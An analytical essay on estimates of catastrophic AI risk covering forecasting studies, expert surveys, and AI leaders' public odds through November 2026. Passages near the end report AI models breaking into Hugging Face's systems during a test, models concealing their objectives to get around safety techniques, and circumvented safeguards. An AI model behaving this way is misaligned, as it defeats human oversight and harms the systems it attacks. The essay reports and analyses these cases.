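In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate what they called the Compton constant, the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark said that it wasn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". According to PC Gamer, he thinks that several companies calculating the figure by a common method would create political pressure to take safety seriously. His own calculations gave a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity.

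Despite this section's title, Compton's figure probably didn't come from a calculation. The Los Alamos physicists' calculation depended on the repulsion between nuclei, which Hawkins and colleagues counted among the best understood phenomena in physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI more capable than people would behave, or a record of past failures like Ullian's. The figures that heads of AI companies have given, such as Amodei's 25%, don't come from this kind of calculation either.

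Tegmark's proposal could still be useful, because a company that published a calculation would also have to publish its assumptions, and outsiders could challenge them as Feynman challenged NASA's. The press accounts mention no level of risk at which a company would have to stop. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety nonprofit, comes closer to naming one. According to Fortune (2025), he said even a 1% chance of extinction is "not acceptable". A company that adopted a limit like his would also have to let someone else measure the risk and keep the limit fixed, because NASA's officials stayed within their rules by rewriting them.

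## Experiments and surveys on how officials use probabilities

Most officials who give or hear odds of disaster must use their own judgment, without the nuclear theory that the Los Alamos physicists could rely on or the test records that Feynman had. Researchers have tested the judgment of military officers and civil servants, and have asked experts for the odds that AI will cause a catastrophe.

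### Do numbers make people bolder?

The analysts Sherman Kent called "poets" distrusted numerical odds, and some agencies still do. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. One fear is that a figure such as 65% looks scientific, so a leader who hears it will take risks on thin evidence.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, ran an experiment with 407 people at two American military colleges, most of them officers at about the rank of colonel. Participants read invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local security forces. Some, chosen at random, saw the odds in words, and the others saw them in numbers, with "likely" replaced by 65% and "very likely" by 80%. They then rated their support for acting and for waiting for more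 information on seven-point scales.

Among the 208 officials who read all three kinds of proposal, numerical probabilities lowered average support for acting by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Among the other 199, who read only one version of the hostage story, they lowered support for acting from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. The 208 reacted about as strongly to that version, and 1,458 online volunteers became more cautious in nearly every story. Numerical probabilities therefore did not make any group more willing to act on average, and they made officials clearly more cautious in one case.

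Friedman and colleagues don't know whether this caution came from closer thought or from a dislike of numbers. The hostage story suggests one possible reason. In words, the hostages were "likely" to be at the compound, and commandos were "very likely" to get them out alive if they were there, which sounds encouraging. In numbers, those chances were 65% and 80%, which multiply to a 52% chance of success. If the raid failed, the captors would almost certainly kill the hostages.

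If the result carries over to real decisions, a president who heard "25%" instead of "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs would have been somewhat more hesitant. But the effect was less than one point on the scale, and average support stayed above the midpoint.

Stating a probability can also correct the impression that worried experts think a disaster is likely. In October 2005, researchers asked public health experts and technology experts for the chance that the H5N1 bird flu virus would start spreading efficiently between people within three years. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that most of the health experts said about 10% and the technology experts gave higher figures. The article's most likely explanation is that the technology experts had noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed a high probability. But a 10% chance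 was enough to justify the worry, because the experts expected the virus to kill 15% of the people who caught it. People who guess an AI executive's odds from the executive's tone could make the same mistake.

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some participants answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The researchers graded the answers using the Brier score, the squared gap between each estimate and the truth. Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases because they gave more estimates close to 0% or 100%. Among the better-scoring half of participants, the format made no significant difference. An untrained person's estimate of 1% or 99% therefore deserves more suspicion than one nearer the middle.

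### How often near-certain judgments are right

Jeffrey Friedman followed this with a much larger study. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries, all students at four advanced military colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and a smaller number were forecasts.

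| Officials' estimate | Share of those statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 57% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| 10% | 32% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

When officials claimed complete certainty, at 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The officials knew which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every judgment less certain.

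On the first day of the missile crisis, McNamara called a Soviet response by force "almost certain". Officials in the study who used that phrase were wrong about one time in three. Officials are also overconfident when they give low probabilities, and that error matters more for catastrophes. If events that officials rate at 10% happen 32% of the time, a leader told "only 10%" may be facing a much larger risk.

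But it would be wrong to triple every 10% estimate of disaster. Many survey questions came in mirrored pairs in which one statement had to be true, so true statements were common. World wars are rare, so a 10% estimate for one could easily be too high.

The officials also had little reason to think hard about their survey answers, since they faced no consequences for being wrong. Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition and cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident. Careful staff work may remove some of the bias, but a leader's offhand remark to a journalist is more like a survey answer.

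Participants also tended to overestimate the chance that the statement they were shown was true. For example, half of them estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they came to 110%. People apparently find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. P(doom) questions ask for the chance of disaster, so the answers may be too high for the same reason. An error of five points would hardly change an estimate of 60%, but it would be half of an estimate of 10%.

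Some of the overconfidence was easy to correct. A randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading about how earlier participants had gone wrong before taking the survey. Its average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the control group. Lower scores are better, and both groups did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

Surveys that let people write in any percentage often show a surplus of answers at 50, even for unlikely events such as dying from breast cancer. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) reported two studies in which the surplus vanished when respondents had a scale with the possible answers marked. They concluded that some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", to say they have no idea. In *What Number is “Fifty-Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) looked for ways to redistribute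 the extra 50s, because analysts who take them literally will get the wrong answer.

This fits Obama's "50-50" on Osama bin Laden, and it could explain the upper end of Kennedy's estimate of between "one out of three and even". It fits less well with the 50% in the 2022 assessment of Russian nuclear use, since intelligence analysts write for readers who act on their figures. Nobody outside the government can check how the analysts reached that figure.

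A "don't know" recorded as 50% also distorts averages. Suppose nine advisers put a risk at 2% and a tenth, who has no idea, says 50%. The average is 6.8%, more than three times the other nine advisers' estimate. The median, the middle answer when all ten are put in order, is still 2%.

### Memory and imaginary stakes

Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth's *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975) reports a study of hindsight bias in which students estimated the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow. After the visits, Fischhoff and Beyth unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates. The students generally remembered giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had happened and, to a lesser extent, lower odds to events they believed had not.

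That weaker effect applies to Kennedy, because he recalled the odds of a war that did not happen. The experiment therefore gives little reason to raise his estimate much. It gives more reason to distrust people who say after a disaster that they had always expected it.

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Charles Holt and Susan Laury compared how people gamble with real and imaginary money. They offered people pairs of gambles, such as a safer one that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or 10 cents. People became clearly more cautious when Holt and Laury multiplied the sums by 20 or more and actually paid out, but chose much as they had for a few dollars when the larger sums were imaginary.

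So officials who approve a raid on paper may be bolder than they would be with real soldiers, and people who tell an interviewer what risk of extinction would be worth taking may overstate the risk they would accept. But the largest prizes in the experiment were a few hundred dollars, and nobody has run a version with many other people's lives at stake.

### The 2022 extinction tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They gave estimates, debated them in teams and could revise them. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported the main results in 2023. A catastrophe here means the deaths of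 at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate for AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. These figures predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely changed either side's estimates.

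The choice of participants explains some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually worried about extinction.

The wording of the question can matter even more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, asking for extinction risk as odds ("1 in so many") produced estimates about a million times lower than asking for a percentage. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the size of the effect surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among experts, who had mostly formed a view already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a hundredfold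 effect would exceed the disagreement between the two groups. Journalists nearly always ask AI leaders for a percentage, the format that produced the higher estimates.

### How the shorter forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions with nearer deadlines, and 38 of the 172 had answers by September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the results. AI progressed faster than almost anyone in the tournament expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

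| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove all of them. If they were, they would together favour the experts by about 65 to one. A single result favours the experts by a factor of only two to four, which is still evidence that they understood the pace of AI better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, describes a similar pattern in an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated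 progress at first. By the second year the researchers had improved, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

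The researchers also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk were all close to zero. An AI executive who correctly predicted the rapid progress of the past few years has therefore earned some trust about the speed of AI, but that record is weak evidence that their p(doom) is right.

Faster progress should still raise some estimates. In 2022 the superforecasters said they would more than quadruple their odds of extinction from AI if AI matched human abilities, or transformed the economy, by 2070. That would raise their estimate from 0.38% to more than 1.5%, about half the experts' figure. So the two groups disagreed partly about when powerful AI would arrive and partly about how dangerous it would be. The resolved questions mainly provide evidence about when it would arrive.

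### Why AI experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who considers it effectively zero. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. The survey asked how far they agreed with nine statements, but did not ask them to estimate the probability of such a catastrophe.

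The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw future AI as a controllable tool that people could turn off if it misbehaved, while the other expected advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation. About 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These views are compatible if some respondents think a catastrophe is unlikely but would be very serious.

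People in the "tool" group knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

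Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the correlation is weak, and the causation could run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also had participants read one of four articles, three of them warnings about technology, and their views hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, though reading a short passage is a weak test. Only about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

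If AI experts hold two views of what AI is, the average of their estimates describes neither. A leader whose p(doom) is 10% may think AI is probably a tool but has a one-in-ten chance of being something much worse. Another with the same estimate may expect AI to have its own goals but think engineers will probably control it. These two leaders would want different precautions.

### The 2026 survey of 272 experts

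For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, participants saw the group's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

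The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for some of the highest-rated risks.

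| Risk | Carrying on as now | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks that use AI | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Race between AI developers | 16.6% | 7% |

"Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable harm to things like democracy, so these are not odds of extinction. Forecasts from earlier tournaments, where a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a trial because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Even at $100 billion, an expert who added up losses over five years could reach the threshold without expecting any single disaster.

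The answer format may also have pushed the figures up. Someone with no idea of the odds who spreads 100 points evenly over five levels gives catastrophe 20%, much as they might write 50% in an open box. The highest averages in the survey are close to 20%. The experts rated some risks much lower than others, so they weren't all guessing, but we can't tell from the averages how many were.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, an article about the fear of an AI-designed pathogen, gives the 12% figures but defines catastrophe by deaths and financial damage, leaving out harm to things like democracy. A reader could easily mistake 12% for the chance of a man-made plague by 2030, which no expert in the survey estimated.

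The survey comes closer than most p(doom) figures to what a decision requires, because the experts estimated the risk under two courses of action. For dangerous capabilities, they thought that pragmatic efforts would reduce the risk by about ten percentage points. That difference is for society as a whole, not for any one company. It is also rough, because the researchers did not specify the efforts and each expert may have imagined different ones. Neither scenario had companies stop building more powerful AI.

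Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. They chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack.

### No score for the end of the world

Nobody can measure anyone's calibration on events that would end or cripple civilisation. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, extending track records from nearer milestones to such long-range questions is an open problem.

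The tournament's next batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Even in 2100, humanity's survival would do little to show which group better estimated the risk of extinction from AI. The experts' estimate implied a 97% chance of survival and the superforecasters' 99.62%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to one.

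## What leaders of AI companies have said about the odds

The 272 experts rated defined harms over a fixed period, but heads of AI companies have mostly talked about the odds in interviews, essays and posts, where nobody set the event or the period for them. The table lists the main public statements, including some by people who don't run a company. Lila Ibrahim is an executive at Google DeepMind, Evan Hubinger leads a research team at Anthropic, and Paul Christiano is a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026.

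| Date | Speaker | Words | Event | Period or condition | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Sam Altman, later head of OpenAI | "Probably the greatest threat" | The end of humanity | None | Blog readers |
| May 2023 | Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and others | "A global priority" | Extinction from AI | None | The public |
| October 2023 | Amodei | 10% to 25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None | Podcast listeners |
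| March 2024 | Elon Musk, head of xAI | About 10% or 20% | AI ends humanity | None | A technology conference |
| June 2025 | Sundar Pichai, head of Google | "Actually pretty high" | P(doom), undefined | Before humanity rallies | Podcast listeners |
| July 2025 | Musk | "Most likely it'll be good" | How AI turns out | None | The public, after a model release |
| September 2025 | Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | A conference in Washington |
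| August 2026 | Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind | "It's not zero" | Human extinction | None | Fortune magazine |
| By September 2026 | Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | P(doom), undefined | None | The press |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Users of X |
| September 2026 | Christiano | "Could" | Most people die | If people lose control of superintelligence | The public |
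| October 2026 | Anthropic | "Could" | "Catastrophic or existential risks" | Without appropriate safeguards | Investors |
| November 2026 | Amodei | "Very small" | AI's risks in general | With the right choices | Readers of his website |

Only Hubinger's estimate has a deadline.

### Altman's warnings and the 2023 statement

In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He was ranking threats by how much they could destroy. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

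Later that year Altman told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was at least half joking, so it would be unfair to assign him the figure of about 75% that "probable" means on Sherman Kent's scale. His more recent statements also use words rather than numbers. In 2026 he told Axios that AI models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Scribner.

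In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, paraphrases it as a call to treat the risk as seriously as nuclear war, which is slightly stronger than the original.

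The signatories did not have to agree on any odds. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% could have signed, since that comes to 8 million expected deaths, and so could someone who put it at 50%. The statement is good evidence that the heads of three leading companies were willing to say publicly that extinction was a real possibility. It doesn't show how likely any of them thought it was, or whether they thought their own companies were raising or lowering the risk.

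### What Amodei's and Musk's figures cover

Amodei gave his first well-known figure on a podcast in October 2023, when he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. He counted failures of the AI itself, misuse of AI by people or governments, and conflicts AI might cause, and many of these catastrophes would leave survivors.

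Later accounts often drop that distinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives the range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, and an Axios column describes it as the chance that AI "wipes away our species". Scribner describes it fairly, as the odds of "a catastrophic outcome".

Amodei's 25% from September 2025 has been reinterpreted in the same way. He said things might go "really, really badly". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* describes this as a society-ending disaster, and Royle adds in brackets that the future in question is "our existence". Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, a 10% chance that it helps a dictatorship take over the world for good, and a 10% chance that it causes a terrible war could truthfully say there is a 25% chance of things going really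 badly. A reader who took this as the odds of extinction would overestimate that person's figure by a factor of five.

Amodei's two statements are weak evidence that he had become more worried. He first gave a range of 10% to 25% and later a flat 25%, but the question and the wording both changed, and 25% was already within the earlier range.

Musk's odds are closer to odds of extinction. In March 2024 he said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. Later accounts tend to give only the top of the range. Axios reported that he put the chance "as high as 20%", and Scribner "around 20%".

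In July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Company heads rarely explain why they accept the odds they have given. Musk's reason, which concerns his values more than his beliefs, may be a good one for accepting the risk for himself, but the other people who would die might not share his curiosity.

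The period an estimate covers can matter as much as the event it describes. According to Royle, Hinton's 10% to 20% covers the next three decades, while Hubinger's 10% covers only one. If the risk is the same every year, Hinton's range is about 0.35% to 0.75% a year and Hubinger's estimate is a little over 1%. Although Hubinger's 10% matches the bottom of Hinton's range, it implies an annual risk about 1.4 to 3 times as high as Hinton's.

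### Leaders who give no figure

Pichai said on the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast that he was optimistic about p(doom), but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". According to Axios, he argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe. He was therefore talking about two probabilities, one before people respond to the danger and one after. Someone might put the first at 30% and the second at 3%, and be both alarmed and optimistic.

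This argument is reasonable as long as people can see the danger in time, but they often can't. American analysts did not learn the extent of the Soviet alert during Able Archer until two weeks after the exercise ended. Pichai's optimism depends on the warning signs from AI being clearer than that, and on companies and governments acting on them.

Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement. When Fortune asked her for the odds in August 2026, she answered, "It's not zero", and said that anything beyond that would be guessing. Her answer is consistent with odds of one in a billion or 90%, but she avoids presenting a guess as a measurement. Royle reports that she thinks it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk.

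LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, is the best-known sceptic among these leaders. He agrees that any figure is a wild guess, but he ranks the risk well below a nuclear holocaust. How reassuring this is depends on the odds of a nuclear holocaust. Someone who thinks those are 10% this century could agree with LeCun and still put the risk from AI at 1%, or 80 million expected deaths.

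Other company heads have objected to the warnings. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2017 that people who talked up AI doomsday scenarios were being irresponsible. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of thinking AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Neither remark includes odds. Someone can think talk of doom is harmful and still privately put the risk at a few per cent, so these remarks are better evidence of what Zuckerberg and Huang want people to say than of what they believe about the danger.

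### The resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure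 they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such a technology.

In the passage that later caused confusion, Coxon wrote that the people who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

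Hubinger also stressed that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He was worried about superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build ever more capable successors. His estimate therefore combines the chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years and the chance that it then kills everyone. He must put the second chance above 20% if he thinks there is an even chance that superintelligence arrives in time, but only above 10% if he is sure that it will.

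Another Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, backed Coxon, stressing that he was speaking only for himself. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right about seniority, the decision-makers at these companies put the odds higher than the typical researcher does. But he gave no figures, and he can speak with much more authority about Anthropic than about other companies.

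Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon's post. He wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. "Expect" suggests that he puts the chance of losing control above 50%, but only if companies go ahead without better methods, and he gave no odds for the deaths. His statement therefore can't be compared with Hubinger's 10%, although it sounds more alarming.

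Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Hinton, Musk and Amodei had been giving similar odds for years, but the audience and circumstances had changed. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, which Coxon told Wired was one of his reasons for speaking out. Axios suggests that people inside a lab can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while nobody outside would board a plane at those odds.

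That may be a fair description of how researchers talk, but it isn't very comforting. If an engineer were so uncertain about a new aircraft that their best guess was a 10% chance of a crash, they would have good reason to keep it on the ground.

Some of the coverage garbled the odds further. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon and combines it with Coxon's date. According to a photo caption in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), Hubinger put the probability that AI "could kill humans" within a decade above 10%. His claim was about extinction, but the caption omits the word "all", so its version would be true if AI killed even one person.

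In her September article, Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when asked specifically about this happening through loss of control of advanced AI. She calls the second figure close to Hubinger's. But Hubinger's claim is much stronger, because the survey questions also covered outcomes that people would survive and set no ten-year limit. The survey's two figures are also hard to reconcile. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so the more specific question should have produced the lower answer.

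Hubinger's critics mostly accepted that he was sincere. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who doesn't work at OpenAI or Anthropic, credits him with being clear about which event he meant. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Lambert says he thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he wants a debate about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks. He thinks that working at the leading companies distorts people's forecasts. He expects AI self-improvement to remain difficult because people are still a bottleneck in building models and AI is weak at some kinds of reasoning.

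Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits said in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future, so his point is compatible with Hubinger's view that the danger comes from later systems.

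Anthropic's reply contained no odds. A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the enormous benefits and the unprecedented risks. City AM quotes no denial of Hubinger's estimate.

### What Anthropic told investors

Seven weeks later Anthropic had to describe the danger in a prospectus. Companies must file one with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, before selling shares to the American public, and it must list the main risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, although The Straits Times had reported on the planned warnings four weeks earlier.

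The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing takes up more than 90 of roughly 300 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in it, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Much of the section covers ordinary business matters, such as Anthropic's huge commitments to pay for computing.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence in which Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence is hedged in three ways. Anthropic reports other people's concerns without saying whether it shares them, uses the word "could", and limits the danger to AI that developers build and run without "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures".

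This last condition is much like the one Maxwell wrongly added to Hubinger's estimate. Because of it, a reader who expects Anthropic's safeguards to work could take the prospectus as a warning about other companies. But elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

None of these accounts of the filing reports a probability of catastrophe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read the filing closely, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks the company played down the danger to sound as much like a normal business as possible. That fits the text, but lawyers write risk sections to list whatever might go wrong, and few companies attach odds to any of it. The lack of a number is therefore weak evidence about what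 Anthropic's leaders believe.

Some specific warnings are more informative. Nolan reports that Anthropic said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurance premium would put a market price on the risk. Without one, outsiders have to rely on what the companies say.

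The people buying the shares will have little power to act on those warnings. Amodei and his six co-founders will control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors.

### "Very small"

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on AI legislation and the company's own safety measures. In it, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it "very small", though never zero.

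This is consistent with Amodei's 25%. Suppose the chance of things going really badly is 1% if people make the right choices and 40% if they don't. An overall chance of 25% then implies only about a 38% chance that people make the right choices. A reader who saw only Amodei's second statement would be far too reassured. The choices he means also include those of the societies that govern AI, so they aren't all his to make.

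"Very small" is as vague as the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance". It could mean 1% or one in a million, which across 8 billion people is the difference between 80 million expected deaths and 8,000. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei merely asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei does give some reasons, for example that careful training and the ability to look inside a model make people less likely to lose control of it. Those are reasons to think that care lowers the risk, but they don't show by how much.

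The essay is more useful on how Anthropic itself changes the risk, which p(doom) leaves out. Amodei writes that he helped found the company on the theory that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be otherwise. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but he estimates neither the reduction in risk nor the speedup. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But a person can think that safe AI is possible and still put the chance of disaster at 25%, so this condition sets no limit on the risk.

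Amodei's earlier essays also contain warnings without odds. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet, which he thought could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if nobody died, that would count as a catastrophe in the 2025 expert survey, where the threshold was $100 billion.

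Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a post a few hours after Amodei's November essay. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes them as wanting "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wanted companies to show that their safeguards were sufficient before going past each limit. Deciding what is sufficient requires some idea of how much risk is acceptable, and the quoted passages don't include one.

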